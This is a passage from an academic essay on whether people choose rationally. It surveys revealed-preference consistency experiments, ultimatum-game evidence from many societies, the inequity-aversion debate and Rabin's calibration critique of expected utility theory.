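Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a much stricter test on a broader group, 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a person divided points between a blue account and a red one along a budget line drawn at random by computer. The equivalent of a coin toss then decided which account determined the payoff. The test was strict enough that every simulated random chooser broke GARP.

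Only 22.8 per cent of the real participants had no violations. Their average score was 0.881, against 0.659 for random choosers, and 45.2 per cent scored above 0.95. An average of 0.881 means that people's budgets had to be cut by about 12 per cent on average to remove the contradictions. Whether that counts as passing depends on the standard. On average, people were neither perfectly consistent nor without any stable preferences, but they were a good deal closer to perfect consistency.

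People can also score perfectly while making poor choices. Suppose the budget allows at most 50 blue points or 100 red ones, and someone takes 40 blue and 20 red. This gives them an even chance of ending up with 40 points or 20, but taking 20 blue and 40 red would have given them the same chances for four-fifths of the budget. Economists call the choice dominated, because no attitude to risk can justify it. Yet someone who chooses only blue points, whatever their price, satisfies GARP perfectly, and 29 of the Dutch subjects almost always chose the same end of the budget line. Choi and colleagues therefore added a mirror image of each choice, with the colours swapped, so that anyone who favoured a colour at the wrong price would contradict themselves. When they scored everyone again, the average fell to 0.733.

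Choi and colleagues also compared the original scores with household wealth. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more wealth among households with similar income, education, occupation and family structure. The main estimate, 18 per cent, comes from 517 households in which the person who handled the finances had taken part and was at least 35. It is imprecise but statistically significant (p = 0.017), and controlling for income in earlier years barely changed it. When they replaced Afriat's index with a stricter one of Varian's, the link was weaker and significant only at the 10 per cent level. They concluded that the experiment measures an ability to make good decisions that applies across different parts of life.

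Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, give a reason to doubt that conclusion. They gave a similar risk task, with 22 budgets, to 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China, and scored the same people's purchases of meat and vegetables over 24 months. The average scores were almost identical (0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket), but a person's score in one did not predict their score in the other. Consistency in the risk task was moderately correlated with consistency in two other experimental tasks, on giving and on food. If the index measures a skill, the skill may be specific to this kind of task.

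Chen's team also shuffled each person's spending shares across their budgets to see how consistent that person would look if they ignored prices. Against this benchmark, 77 per cent of the customers came close to maximising a utility function in the experiment, but only 23 per cent did in the shop. People could have got most of the high scores in the shop without responding to prices. The shop is also less controlled than the experiment. Chen and colleagues found that the season affected consistency there, and someone whose tastes change, such as by wanting more stew in winter, can look inconsistent without being irrational.

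### From any utility function to expected utility

Expected utility theory demands more than a stable ranking. In the Dutch experiment, a risk-averse person who obeys it divides their points so that

u′(blue) / u′(red) = price of blue / price of red,

where u′ is the extra utility of one more point, which falls as the person gets more points. Suppose that a blue point costs two tokens, a red point costs one, and someone with 80 tokens buys 20 blue and 40 red. Later blue costs three, red still costs one, and the same person, now with 110 tokens, buys 25 blue and 35 red. These choices satisfy GARP, since the later bundle would have cost 85 tokens at the earlier prices, more than the person had. But blue has become dearer relative to red, and the person has responded by holding more blue and less red. The formula requires u′(20)/u′(40) to equal 2 and u′(25)/u′(35) to equal 3. Since u′ falls,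 the first ratio cannot be smaller than the second, so no risk-averse expected utility function fits.

*Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2021) looked for contradictions of this kind in the Dutch data and in two similar experiments on panels of American adults, with 3,724 subjects in all. Only five subjects fitted risk-averse expected utility exactly, but an exact fit is a harsh standard for 25 choices. When the statistical test allowed for error, it rejected the theory at only moderate rates. Satisfying GARP perfectly, and so choosing as if maximising some utility function, was a poor guide to whether a subject fitted expected utility. The subjects who did so varied as much in their distance from expected utility as the whole sample, and many of them had made at least one dominated choice.

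In *Ever since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested all the axioms of expected utility at once, using 168 people who each made 50 choices among three equally likely accounts. In the 2021 version, they reported that most subjects' departures from independence, the axiom made famous by the Allais problem, were small beside their failures to keep a consistent ranking or to avoid dominated choices. Theories that drop independence and keep the other axioms can therefore improve only a little on expected utility in this setting. This also limits how far a defender can retreat to the bare model, which requires only a consistent ranking, because much of the failure of expected utility comes from violations of that requirement or of the ban on dominated choices, the next one added to it.

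The same team got a different pattern when people did not know all the odds. In Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), *Ever since Ellsberg*, 154 people again made 50 choices among three accounts, but knew the exact chance of only one account, a third. Twenty satisfied GARP exactly, and nobody fitted expected utility exactly. The share scoring above 0.9 on versions of the efficiency index fell as the models became stricter. It was about 68 per cent when the model required only a stable ranking that avoided dominated choices on the known odds and treated the two uncertain accounts alike, 45 per cent when people also had to act as if all three accounts were equally likely, and 29 per cent for expected utility.

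The descriptive charge therefore succeeds against anyone who takes generosity, or a preference for A and D in the Allais problem, as proof that people lack stable preferences. Most people come close to having stable preferences when the budgets are clear and the choices are few. But the bare model fits them partly because it rules out so little behaviour. To predict how much insurance people will buy, economists use expected utility, which fits far fewer people.

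## Does the ultimatum game refute rationality or only selfishness?

Most of the students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment gave money away consistently, as if they were maximising a utility function that included another person's earnings. They made those choices alone, whereas a responder in the ultimatum game reacts to someone else's proposal. Many responders reject an offer of $2, which leaves both players with nothing. Economists have argued for decades over what such a refusal contradicts, and the answer depends partly on which prediction they compare it with.

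### Two predictions for the same game

If both players care only about money, subgame perfection predicts that the proposer will keep all or nearly all of it. When they divide $10 in steps of five cents, the proposer offers either five cents or nothing. An offer of nothing is possible because the responder is indifferent between accepting and rejecting it.

Nash equilibrium allows two selfish players to settle on any division, because it does not rule out a responder's empty threat to refuse anything less. But in equilibrium a selfish responder never refuses a positive offer, since accepting even $2 is better than getting nothing. A generous offer is therefore evidence only against the five-cent prediction, while a refusal of $2 is evidence against selfishness under either kind of equilibrium.

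### The same prediction in a market

*Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues, 1991) compared two games in four countries. In the bargaining game, agreements differed from the selfish equilibrium in all four, and a substantial share of pairs failed to agree. The results also differed from country to country.

In the market game, several proposers each offered a single responder a share of $10. The responder could accept or refuse the highest offer, and the losing proposers got nothing. If everyone is selfish, subgame perfection gives the responder $9.95 or $10. If five proposers all offered $9.90, each would have a one-in-five chance of keeping ten cents, so each would do better to offer $9.95 and keep five cents for certain. Play converged to this equilibrium in all four countries, and by the seventh round the responder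 was getting between $9.95 and $10.

The market results make it hard to blame the bargaining results on confused subjects or bad translation, since similar subjects in the same cities reached the equilibrium of the market game. They also make it harder to call the selfish prediction a straw man, because it was almost exactly right in the market, even though it gave one player nearly everything.

An economist who finds subgame perfection too demanding could use Nash equilibrium as the benchmark instead. That would accommodate the generous offers in bargaining, but the economist could no longer claim to have predicted the price in the market. As Fehr and Schmidt (2009) point out in *On Inequity Aversion*, any division is a Nash equilibrium in the market game as well. If the responder planned to accept $6 and refuse anything higher, no proposer would gain by offering more than $6. Subgame perfection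 rules out such a plan because nobody would carry it out, but Nash equilibrium allows it.

### Fifteen societies

Until the late 1990s, nearly all subjects in these games were university students, who offer 40 to 45 per cent of the money on average. *Economic man in cross-cultural perspective* extended the ultimatum game to 564 pairs of foragers, herders and small-scale farmers in twelve countries. Each pair played once, anonymously, for at least a day's local wages.

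| Group | Average offer | Offers refused | Offers of 20 per cent or less refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |

Responders behaved as the selfish model predicts in about half the societies. The Machiguenga rejected only one offer, although more than three-quarters of their offers were below 30 per cent. Proposers did not follow the model in any society, since offers of the smallest possible amount were uncommon even where responders would have accepted them.

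A selfish proposer might still make a large offer for fear of a refusal. To check this, Henrich's team used the refusals in each group that had any to estimate which offer would have earned a proposer the most on average. The average offer was higher than this in all of these groups. Proposers may have been generous, cautious about a risk they could not judge, or expecting more refusals than they would have met. In a commentary on the article, the economist Daniel Zizzo noted that the team's own analysis allowed pessimism combined with a dislike of unknown odds to explain the offers. He took this as a sign that cross-cultural differences might come from how people think as well as what they want.

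Refusals are easier to interpret, because a responder does not have to guess what anyone will do. But two other commentators, Roger Sullivan and Henry Lyle, doubted that the players were anonymous. The Au, the Gnau and the Hadza had the highest refusal rates, and Henrich's team had itself said that keeping a secret is nearly impossible in these groups. Someone who expects the village to find out might refuse money to avoid owing a favour, which could be selfish in the long run. The team replied that only the experimenter could learn what a player had chosen, and that players in most of the societies knew and trusted this person, but admitted that they could not completely rule out this possibility.

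Offers also depend on how an experimenter presents the game. Vernon Smith reported in his commentary that he and his colleagues had varied the average offer of American undergraduates between 27.8 and 44.1 per cent by making players earn the role of proposer and by describing the game as a sale. That range covers most of the gap between the Machiguenga and the Aché, so an average offer from a single version of the game is weak evidence of how selfish a population is.

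### Binmore's objection and the reply

Binmore's commentary denied that economic theory has a selfishness axiom and also criticised how Henrich's team derived the five-cent prediction. The team had written that the prediction follows if all players maximise their income and all know this. Binmore answered that such knowledge might lead players to a Nash equilibrium, but not to any particular one. He thought the many equilibria made the game "very unsuitable" for testing whether experienced people maximise income. Players who learn by trial and error may stay near an equilibrium for a long time once they get close to it, even if it is an equal split.

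The prisoner's dilemma, he argued, is a better test because it has only one equilibrium. In that game and in public goods games, where each player earns most by contributing nothing, people start out fairly cooperative and then learn to act in their own interest. In one experiment by Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr, a member of Henrich's team, about 90 per cent were contributing nothing after ten rounds with changing partners.

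Binmore proposes that people begin by following whatever social norm the experiment brings to mind. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger described a public goods game to her research assistants among the Orma of Kenya, they immediately called it the "harambee" game, after the village collections that pay for schools and similar projects. The Orma contributed generously. Binmore supposes that norms like this survive because, in everyday life, no villager gains by being the only one to break them. On his account, a norm persists in the laboratory if it is also an equilibrium of the game played there, and otherwise fades as players gain experience.

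Henrich's team accepted Binmore's logic but not his account of economics. They used "rationality" to mean consistency, and said that their findings "do not bear on 'rationality' per se". But they argued in their reply that when economists have to assume something about what people want, they routinely assume selfishness, often without saying so. They quoted Francis Edgeworth, one of the founders of neoclassical economics, who wrote in 1881 that self-interest was the first principle of the subject. Their modern examples included models of financial markets and lifetime saving.

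The team also questioned what players in public goods games learn. Someone who is willing to contribute as long as others do can punish free riders in these games only by no longer contributing. Contributions would then fall even if nobody was becoming more selfish. When James Andreoni reshuffled the groups after a series of rounds and restarted the game in 1988, contributions jumped back to about half the maximum before declining again. Players are unlikely to have forgotten how to maximise their earnings between one series and the next. The team added in its reply that playing the ultimatum game repeatedly does not generally lead to income-maximising play.

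Binmore is right that selfish players need not reach any single outcome in the ultimatum game, and the team's claim that proposers should offer the minimum assumes more than selfishness. His account also fits the variety of offers across societies better than a universal taste for equality would. But it does not explain the thirteen refusals among the Hadza, because an income maximiser who has learned nothing about the other players still does better by accepting a small amount than by refusing it.

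### A model of people who dislike inequality

Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had already tried, in 1999, to explain why the same sort of people look fair in some games and ruthless in others. They assumed that players are rational and that some of them dislike unequal outcomes. With two players, the utility of player i is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two players' earnings. The number αᵢ measures how much player i minds being behind, and βᵢ, which is smaller than 1 and no larger than αᵢ, measures how much they mind being ahead. A selfish player has zero for both.

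A responder who refuses gets a utility of zero, since both players earn nothing. If the offer is s dollars out of $10, and s is less than $5, the other player is ahead by 10 − 2s, so the responder accepts only if

s − α(10 − 2s) ≥ 0, or s ≥ 10α / (1 + 2α).

A responder with an α of one half refuses any offer below $2.50. The threshold is $4 when α is 2, and it approaches $5 as α grows. Anyone with an α above one third does best by refusing $2, and proposers who know that such people exist have a reason to offer more.

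In the market game, these same people bid the price up to the maximum. A proposer who dislikes inequality cannot prevent it by holding back, because the responder will accept someone else's offer, so the proposer may as well outbid the others and keep something. Fehr and Schmidt proved that the responder gets the whole sum in the only subgame-perfect outcome, however much the players dislike inequality. The selfish model can therefore predict this market correctly even when the players are not selfish.

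Fehr and Schmidt's theory counts against reading refusals as irrational, since it explains them with a stable utility function and the strictest notion of equilibrium. But it fails in some of the fifteen societies. In the model, nobody offers more than half, yet the average offer among the Lamalera, whale hunters in Indonesia, was 57 per cent. The Au and Gnau refused offers above half about as often as offers below it. No β below 1 allows refusals of offers above half, because accepting them always gives positive utility. Rational people may well have reasons to refuse a large offer, but this model does not include those reasons.

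### What the next dispute was about

In 2005 the game theorist Avner Shaked emailed a "pamphlet" attacking Fehr and Schmidt's work to more than 300 colleagues. He and Binmore developed the criticism into an article that used the theory of inequity aversion as a case study in poor scientific method. The argument that followed confused the question of whether Fehr and Schmidt had shown that their model fits the data with the question of whether the experiments are evidence against selfish equilibrium as a benchmark.

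Binmore and Shaked complained that Fehr and Schmidt had not really derived the mix of αs and βs in the population from ultimatum data, and had used a different mix in later papers on contracts. Fehr and Schmidt replied that they had never claimed the data picked out a single mix. They had chosen one that was consistent with ultimatum results and asked whether it was also roughly consistent with four other games, a test they called "rather crude" at the time. This answers the accusation of misrepresentation, but it makes the model's success less impressive. If many mixes fit the ultimatum game, an economist who chooses among them after seeing results from other games can make the model look better than it is.

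Binmore and Shaked conceded that the model did no worse than selfishness in the market games and in public goods games without punishment. This is weak support for a model with extra parameters. Its advantage is that it explains behaviour in both the ultimatum game and the market game without assuming that people have different preferences in each.

Binmore and Shaked repeated that any division is a Nash equilibrium of the ultimatum game, and suggested that social norms select among the equilibria. Fehr and Schmidt objected that nobody had said which norms exist or which one a given experiment triggers, so this approach could explain an equal split in bargaining and a lopsided one in the market, or the reverse. They accused Binmore and Shaked of "hitting a straw man" themselves. The objection about norms is fair, but Fehr and Schmidt's own theory sometimes has the same weakness. They had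 proved that in a public goods game where players can pay to punish one another, any level of contribution from nothing to everything can be an equilibrium if enough players are willing to punish free riders.

In *Blaming the Messenger* (2009), Catherine Eckel and Herbert Gintis, who had also worked on the fifteen-society study, focused on the refusals. They argued that the number of possible divisions is irrelevant because an outcome in which both players get nothing is not a Nash equilibrium. Strictly speaking, it can be one, since a proposer loses nothing by offering zero to a responder who plans to refuse everything. But the responders in the experiments refused positive offers, which selfish players would not do in any equilibrium.

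They also collected variations that help to show why people refuse. Responders refuse low offers less often when they know that a computer produced them, and when only the proposer knows how much money there is to divide. In a version where the proposer keeps their share whatever the responder does, responders rarely refuse, and proposers offer considerably less. Confusion about the rules is an unlikely explanation, since people would have little reason to be less confused in exactly these cases. The pattern looks more like punishment, which is pointless if it cannot affect the person who deserves it.

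This evidence is a problem for a theory of inequality aversion as well as for selfishness. A split of $2 and $8 is equally unequal whether a person or a computer proposes it, so a utility function that depends only on the two payoffs must assign both offers the same utility. Many economists have kept the assumption of rationality by letting people care about how an outcome came about. Each such addition makes a refusal easier to explain and a violation of rationality harder to find. Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler made this complaint about the rationality assumption in 1998.

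In their short rejoinder, *Experimental Economics*, Binmore and Shaked said that neither reply had challenged any factual statement in their case study. They denied being "mindless defenders of neoclassical economics" and described social preferences and social norms as real phenomena that economists had neglected for too long. The remaining disagreement was mostly about how carefully Fehr and Schmidt had handled their evidence. Nobody in the exchange still defended the view that ultimatum responders care only about money, and nobody argued that refusing an offer is irrational in itself.

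### How much money do players lose?

In 1997, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proposed a different way to judge equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium nobody could earn more by playing differently, so they asked how much more people in experiments could have earned, given how the others actually played. If that amount, called ε, is small, the players are in an approximate equilibrium.

Suppose that, in a $10 game, responders accept every offer of $5 and nine in ten offers of $4. A proposer who offers $5 earns $5, which is 40 cents less than the $5.40 they would earn on average by offering $4. A responder who turns down $2 loses $2. If one proposer in ten offers $2 and responders refuse half of these offers, responders lose only ten cents on average.

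In *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, Levine reports that losses in the ultimatum game averaged 99 cents per player per game, out of $10. Proposers who misjudged the chance of a refusal lost most of this, and responders who gave up money on purpose lost relatively little. A proposer who always offers half never finds out that $4 would usually have been enough. Unless proposers were giving the money away deliberately, their losses suggest that people do not have the accurate expectations that economists usually ascribe to experienced players.

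Levine argues that 99 cents is a fairer measure of the theory's failure than the gap between the predicted offer of five cents and an actual offer of $5. But the 99-cent figure can miss how much the threat of refusal changes offers. Proposers rarely make low offers because they expect responders to refuse them, so responders lose little on average by refusing. A few refusals a year could keep every proposer in a large population offering $4 or $5. The average loss to responders would be tiny, even though their willingness to refuse had moved almost half the money from proposers to them.

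Levine himself also admits that approximate equilibrium permits almost any offer in the ultimatum game. If players may lose up to 99 cents each, there is one approximate equilibrium in which half of the offers are $5 and another in which every offer is five cents. He therefore describes the theory in this game as "correct, but not as useful". In his voting experiment, by contrast, one person's mistakes partly cancel another's, because when some students vote too often, others do better by voting less. In the ultimatum game, a few people who refuse low offers change what is best for every proposer, and play moves further from the selfish prediction. Small departures from selfishness matter a great deal in some games and hardly at all in others, and Levine thinks that behavioural economics should help to identify which games are sensitive to them.

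### A higher bar

Levine (2025), in *Behavioral Mechanism Design as a Benchmark for Experimental Studies*, calls the selfish benchmark "a low bar" because economists know of vast numbers of anomalies and can easily find more. He proposes replacing it with a model that turns an experiment's instructions into numerical predictions without first looking at its results, so that experimenters learn something unexpected when a prediction fails.

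Levine's model has three types of player, each making up a third of the population. Selfish players maximise their own utility. Noisy players choose more or less at random. Ethical players try to make the whole group as well off as possible and commit themselves to doing their part, but each will give up no more than $1 in total over the paid rounds. Levine gets this limit from dictator games, in which one player decides how much of a sum to hand over. Students give about $2.50 out of $10 the first time, and public goods games suggest that giving falls to roughly 27 per cent of its original level with experience, which leaves an average of 67 cents. If only ethical and noisy players give, and noisy players give $1 each, ethical players must also give about $1 each to produce that average.

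All three types are also averse to risk, to a degree that Levine takes from experiments with lotteries. A person who does not yet know whether they will be the proposer or the responder would therefore rather have $5 for certain than an even chance of $9 or $1. Ethical players in the model want equal splits because they make everyone's prospects safer, not because they dislike inequality itself.

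The predictions for the ultimatum game come from working out how ethical responders can best influence selfish proposers. Noisy responders refuse half of all offers, so one offer in six fails whatever its size. A selfish, risk-neutral proposer who offers $4 therefore keeps $6 five times out of six, or $5 on average. To make a $3 offer no more profitable, responders as a whole must refuse it about 29 per cent of the time. Ethical responders can achieve this by refusing a little over a third of $3 offers, and they need to refuse lower offers more often. They could enforce an even split in the same way, but noisy proposers will make low offers regardless, and each refusal destroys $10. Levine calculates that the best compromise is for selfish players to offer $4 and ethical players $5.

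Levine tested the model on fifteen treatments of well-known experiments, including ultimatum games, prisoner's dilemmas, public goods games with and without punishment, a market auction, and a coordination game called the stag hunt. He used only the later rounds, when players had experience. In one treatment, every theory predicts about the same thing. In twelve of the other fourteen, the model came within ten cents of the players' average welfare, converted into money. The selfish benchmark and Fehr and Schmidt's model came that close much less often. Welfare is a lenient test, as Levine acknowledges. The selfish model gets it nearly right in the ultimatum game only because two large errors cancel out. It predicts offers that are too low and no refusals.

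In 1999 John Duffy and Nick Feltovich published an experiment in which people played forty rounds of a $10 ultimatum game. Some players saw only their own results, while others also saw the result of one other pair after each round. Among players who saw only their own results, about 31 per cent of offers were $3, and responders refused 14 per cent of these. Among those who also saw another pair's result, only about 3 per cent of offers were $3, and responders refused 85 per cent of these.

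Levine argues that a fixed taste for fairness cannot explain why responders refused $3 out of $10 less often where stingy offers were common, since the offer is equally unfair in both treatments. If people punish unkindness, they should have refused more often there. He thinks responders refuse to encourage better offers, and stop when refusing no longer serves a purpose. However, the experiment compared two groups rather than following one group as $3 offers spread. If one group happened to contain more tolerant responders, its proposers would have learned to offer $3 because of them. The 85 per cent figure also rests on only about twenty offers. Binmore could claim the result for his view too, by saying that the two groups settled into different equilibria, each with its own idea of an acceptable offer.

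Levine's model predicts that selfish players will offer $4 in both treatments, so it does not predict the difference between the treatments. But he finds that lowering the offer to $3 would reduce welfare by only about two cents. The model therefore gives a precise prediction of welfare but a much less precise one of offers, which is a milder version of the problem with approximate equilibrium.

Levine's 2025 seminar slides, *Theory and Long Term Play in Experimental Economics*, extend the comparison to 29 treatments of nine games. His 2012 book listed the best-shot game, in which only the larger of two contributions counts, among the cases where equilibrium theory is useful and correct. But in the slides he calls every theory's performance in that game "abysmal", with 39 per cent of play departing from subgame perfection.

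In the ultimatum game, the new model's most serious misfit concerns the people it still treats as selfish. Across the two treatments, responders refused 64 of 84 low offers, or 76 per cent. Levine counts an offer as low if it was below $4 where players could watch another pair, or below $3 where they could not. The model cannot produce a refusal rate above 50 per cent, even if every ethical player refuses, because noisy players refuse only half the time and selfish players always accept. Levine concludes that his selfish players must sometimes turn down money as well.

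## Is expected utility over total wealth a fair target?

Levine's model of the ultimatum game assumes that players' dislike of risk matters when they are dividing $10. Whether expected utility theory can accommodate such caution depends on what the utility function applies to. The MBA students who took $800 over an 85 per cent chance of $1,000 were consistent with the theory if their utility was the square root of the prize. But economists who study saving and insurance usually apply the utility function to everything a person owns. Suppose one of those students owns $50,000. Taking the $800 gives a utility of √50,800, or about 225.39. The gamble gives 0.85 × √51,000 + 0.15 × √50,000, or about 225.50, so with the same utility function the student should now gamble.

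A more sharply curved utility function would again predict the choice of $800. But Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, explained that a utility function over total wealth curved enough to account for ordinary caution about small sums also implies more caution about large sums than anyone has.

### From a $10 bet to an absurdity

Rabin's argument concerns someone who refuses a 50-50 bet to lose $10 or gain $11, and who would refuse it at any level of wealth. It assumes that this person maximises the expected utility of total wealth, likes money, and values each extra dollar no more than the one before. For a person with wealth w, refusing the bet means that

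u(w + 11) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 10).

The eleven dollars above w are together worth no more than the ten dollars below it. On average, then, a dollar in the upper stretch is worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar in the lower one. Because dollars never become more valuable as wealth rises, the top of the upper stretch is worth no more than the average there, and the bottom of the lower stretch is worth no less than the average there. So

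u′(w + 11) ≤ (10/11) × u′(w − 10),

where u′ is marginal utility, the value of one more dollar. The two points are $21 apart, so the value of an extra dollar falls by at least 1/11 over those $21.

The person would also refuse the bet if they were $21 richer, so the value of an extra dollar falls by at least another 1/11 over the next $21, and so on. After 50 such steps they are $1,050 richer, and an extra dollar is worth at most (10/11)⁵⁰, or about 0.85 per cent, of what it was worth at the start. Few people who came into $1,050 would then value an extra dollar less than they had valued an extra cent before.

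If dollars lose their value this quickly, even an enormous gain is worth little. *Rabin's calibration theorem revisited* (Balter, Chau and Schweizer, 2022) gives a short proof that divides wealth into blocks of $11. The ten dollars just below w are the least valuable ten in the block that ends at w, so they hold at most 10/11 of its utility. A person who refuses the bet values the block above w no more than those ten dollars, so each block is worth at most 10/11 as much as the block below it.

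Let the next $11 be worth one unit of utility. All the blocks above the person's present wealth, however many there are, are worth at most

1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units.

Going down, the blocks are worth at least 1.1 units, then 1.21, then 1.331, and so on. The first eight add up to about 12.6 units, which is more than 11. Eight blocks are $88, so this person refuses any 50-50 bet with an $88 loss, even if the possible gain is a billion dollars.

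The same reasoning works for larger sums. In Rabin's best-known example, someone who refuses a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $1,000 or gain any amount. Even if we assume only that they refuse the small bet at wealth levels up to $300,000, Balter and colleagues calculate that with $290,000 they would refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $1,000 or gain about $2.4 million.

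Rabin accepted that expected utility is a useful model of why people insure against large losses, but he concluded that it implies near-indifference to risk when the stakes are $10, $100 or even $1,000. He thought economists had failed to notice this because they took the theory "literally—but not seriously", and he found an example in their own laboratories. To cancel out risk aversion, experimenters sometimes pay people in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of cash, because under expected utility a 10 per cent chance is worth exactly twice as much as a 5 per cent chance. But subjects who maximise the expected utility of their wealth are already almost neutral towards such small risks, so this method is unnecessary for them. Subjects who are noticeably risk averse are not maximising expected utility of wealth, so there is little reason to expect the method to work.

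Paul Samuelson had come close to the same result in 1963. He showed that an expected-utility maximiser who would turn down a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $200 at every wealth level in a wide enough range should also turn down a hundred such bets taken together. The hundred bets yield $5,000 on average, with a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money. Samuelson thought that people who found the package attractive were wrongly treating tiny probabilities as zero. Rabin thought that refusing the package was plainly unreasonable and that the theory was at fault.

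### What is a prize?

In *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, the economists James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj make the most precise version of the straw-man charge against this argument. They point out that the axioms of expected utility apply to gambles over "prizes" without specifying what a prize is. It could be a level of total wealth, a change in wealth, or a basket of goods. Each choice gives a different model, and all of them obey the independence axiom. Cox and Sadiraj accept Rabin's theorem for the model in which prizes are levels of total wealth, but deny that it refutes expected utility theory.

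Their counterexample is a person who gets utility from income. A gain of y dollars has a utility of y^0.9 if y is at least 1. Smaller gains and all losses have a utility of 0.9y + 0.1, where y is negative for a loss. A gain of $110 then has a utility of about 68.7 and a loss of $100 has a utility of −89.9, so the 50-50 bet has an average utility of about −10.6, compared with 0.1 for refusing. Wealth does not appear in the formula, so the person refuses the bet at every level of wealth, just as Rabin supposed. Yet they will accept a 50-50 bet that risks losing $1,680 if the possible gain is at least $3,412.

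Auction theorists routinely use this kind of model, but Cox and Sadiraj (2001) note in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory* that someone who cares only about income would put the same number of dollars into a risky asset however rich they became. They found this implausible and proposed a third model, in which utility depends on wealth and income separately. Rabin's argument assumes that utility depends on the sum of the two, so it does not apply to this model.

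Ariel Rubinstein, a game theorist, reached a similar view in *Comments on the Risk and Time Preferences in Economics*, which responded to a lecture Rabin gave in Stockholm in December 2001. He was impressed by the theorem and rushed to add it to his graduate course as a warning about how economists apply expected utility. The theorem's absurd conclusion follows from two assumptions, that people maximise expected utility and that they evaluate final wealth, and he saw no reason to blame expected utility theory for the second.

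Rubinstein supported this with a parallel about time. Suppose Adam will give up two apples tomorrow to get one today whenever he has no apple. If he also judges every trade by the complete schedule of apples he would eat over his life, he must be willing to give up two apples a day for the rest of his life, starting on day 18, for two apples now. Economists who study impatience give Adam a separate set of preferences for each date, rather than concluding that people have no consistent preferences about time. Rubinstein thought economists could likewise give a person separate preferences over gains and losses at each level of wealth.

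He also conceded that defining prizes as final wealth is "the practice of most economists in applying expected utility theory", which weakens the charge. Rabin and Thaler had compared the theory to the dead parrot in the Monty Python sketch, and Rubinstein answered that he doubted the parrot had ever been born, at least as an account of behaviour. But an economist who uses a single utility function to explain both a refused $10 bet and a household's life insurance needs the theory to work as an account of behaviour. Rabin's theorem is a fair criticism of that practice. Unless the theory includes the assumption that prizes are final wealth, though, Rabin and Thaler went too far when they declared "expected utility theory" in general an ex-hypothesis.

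### What hangs on a name

In *Formalizing reference dependence and initial wealth in Rabin's calibration theorem*, the decision theorist Peter Wakker (2005) argues that "utility of income" is another name for the reference dependence of prospect theory, in which the reference point can move from one choice to the next. In expected utility as economists usually understand it, a person's starting wealth is a constant. An experimenter can give the person an extra $1,000 at the start and subtract $1,000 from every prize without affecting any choice, because the person ends up equally rich either way. If the reference point moves, the person's choices can change.

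Under Cox and Sadiraj's own utility function, a person who has just been given $1,000 refuses a 50-50 bet to lose $10 or gain $11. But if the same person has not yet received anything and is offered a choice between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $990 or $1,011, they gamble. The gamble has a utility of about 501.4, and the certain sum about 501.2. Both offers lead to the same amounts of money, and the person chooses differently because the experimenter has described them differently.

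Rubinstein himself saw this problem. He asked what such a person would do if they expected to receive the $1,000 first and then get a last chance to drop the bet. Beforehand, they want to keep the bet, but once they have the money, they want to drop it. A list of preferences for each level of wealth does not determine which preference they act on, so an economist has to add a theory of how people settle such conflicts.

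Cox and Sadiraj could say that their model still satisfies the independence axiom, since it is linear in the probabilities. Under their definition, even loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains, is consistent with expected utility theory. Wakker replies that a purely mathematical reading of the axioms would also allow the value of a dollar to depend on whether the minute is odd or even. Economists would not accept this, because they have conventions about what counts as an outcome. He hopes and prays that they will not apply the "dear term expected utility" to something as irrational as a moving reference point.

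The dispute is partly about terminology. Wakker agrees with Cox and Sadiraj that people evaluate income, and he says the name for this idea does not ultimately matter. But the name matters in practice because many economists treat expected utility as the standard of rational choice. The version based on final wealth has a claim to that status because it makes choices depend on people's final wealth and not on how an offer is worded. Rabin's theorem shows that this version describes choices about small gambles badly. The version based on income describes them better, but it allows the wording to change the choice. Defenders of expected utility therefore cannot use the income version's better fit to defend the wealth version as a standard of rationality.

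### Do the rival theories escape?

Rabin thought that loss aversion explained the refusals. In the simplest case, a person counts gains at face value and losses double. On a coin flip, they refuse to risk $10 to win $11 at any level of wealth, because the loss counts as $20, but they accept a risk of $100 to win $250. The slope of their utility changes sharply at the reference point, which moves as they get richer, so refusing small bets at every level of wealth doesn't commit them to refusing good large ones.

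Cox and Sadiraj replied that similar paradoxes threaten prospect theory and any other theory in which people value extra money less as they gain more of it. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, proved that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general theories that drop expected utility. If every theory fails this test, failing it is no reason to replace one theory with another.

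The threat to prospect theory depends on whether people behave as the new paradoxes assume, and Wakker argues that they do not. Under prospect theory's uneven weighting of probabilities, a typical person treats an even chance of winning as if it were about 42 per cent. To allow for this, the critics assume that a person refuses the $10/$11 bet even when the chance of winning is about 64 per cent, and keeps refusing when the prizes are, say, $990 and $1,011 against a certain $1,000. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates imply that people stop refusing once the certain sum reaches about $15. Cox and Sadiraj explicitly left open whether anyone behaves as they assume. Wakker thinks this question is crucial, because an implausible assumption can lead to an implausible result without discrediting the theory.

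### Does anyone refuse at every level of wealth?

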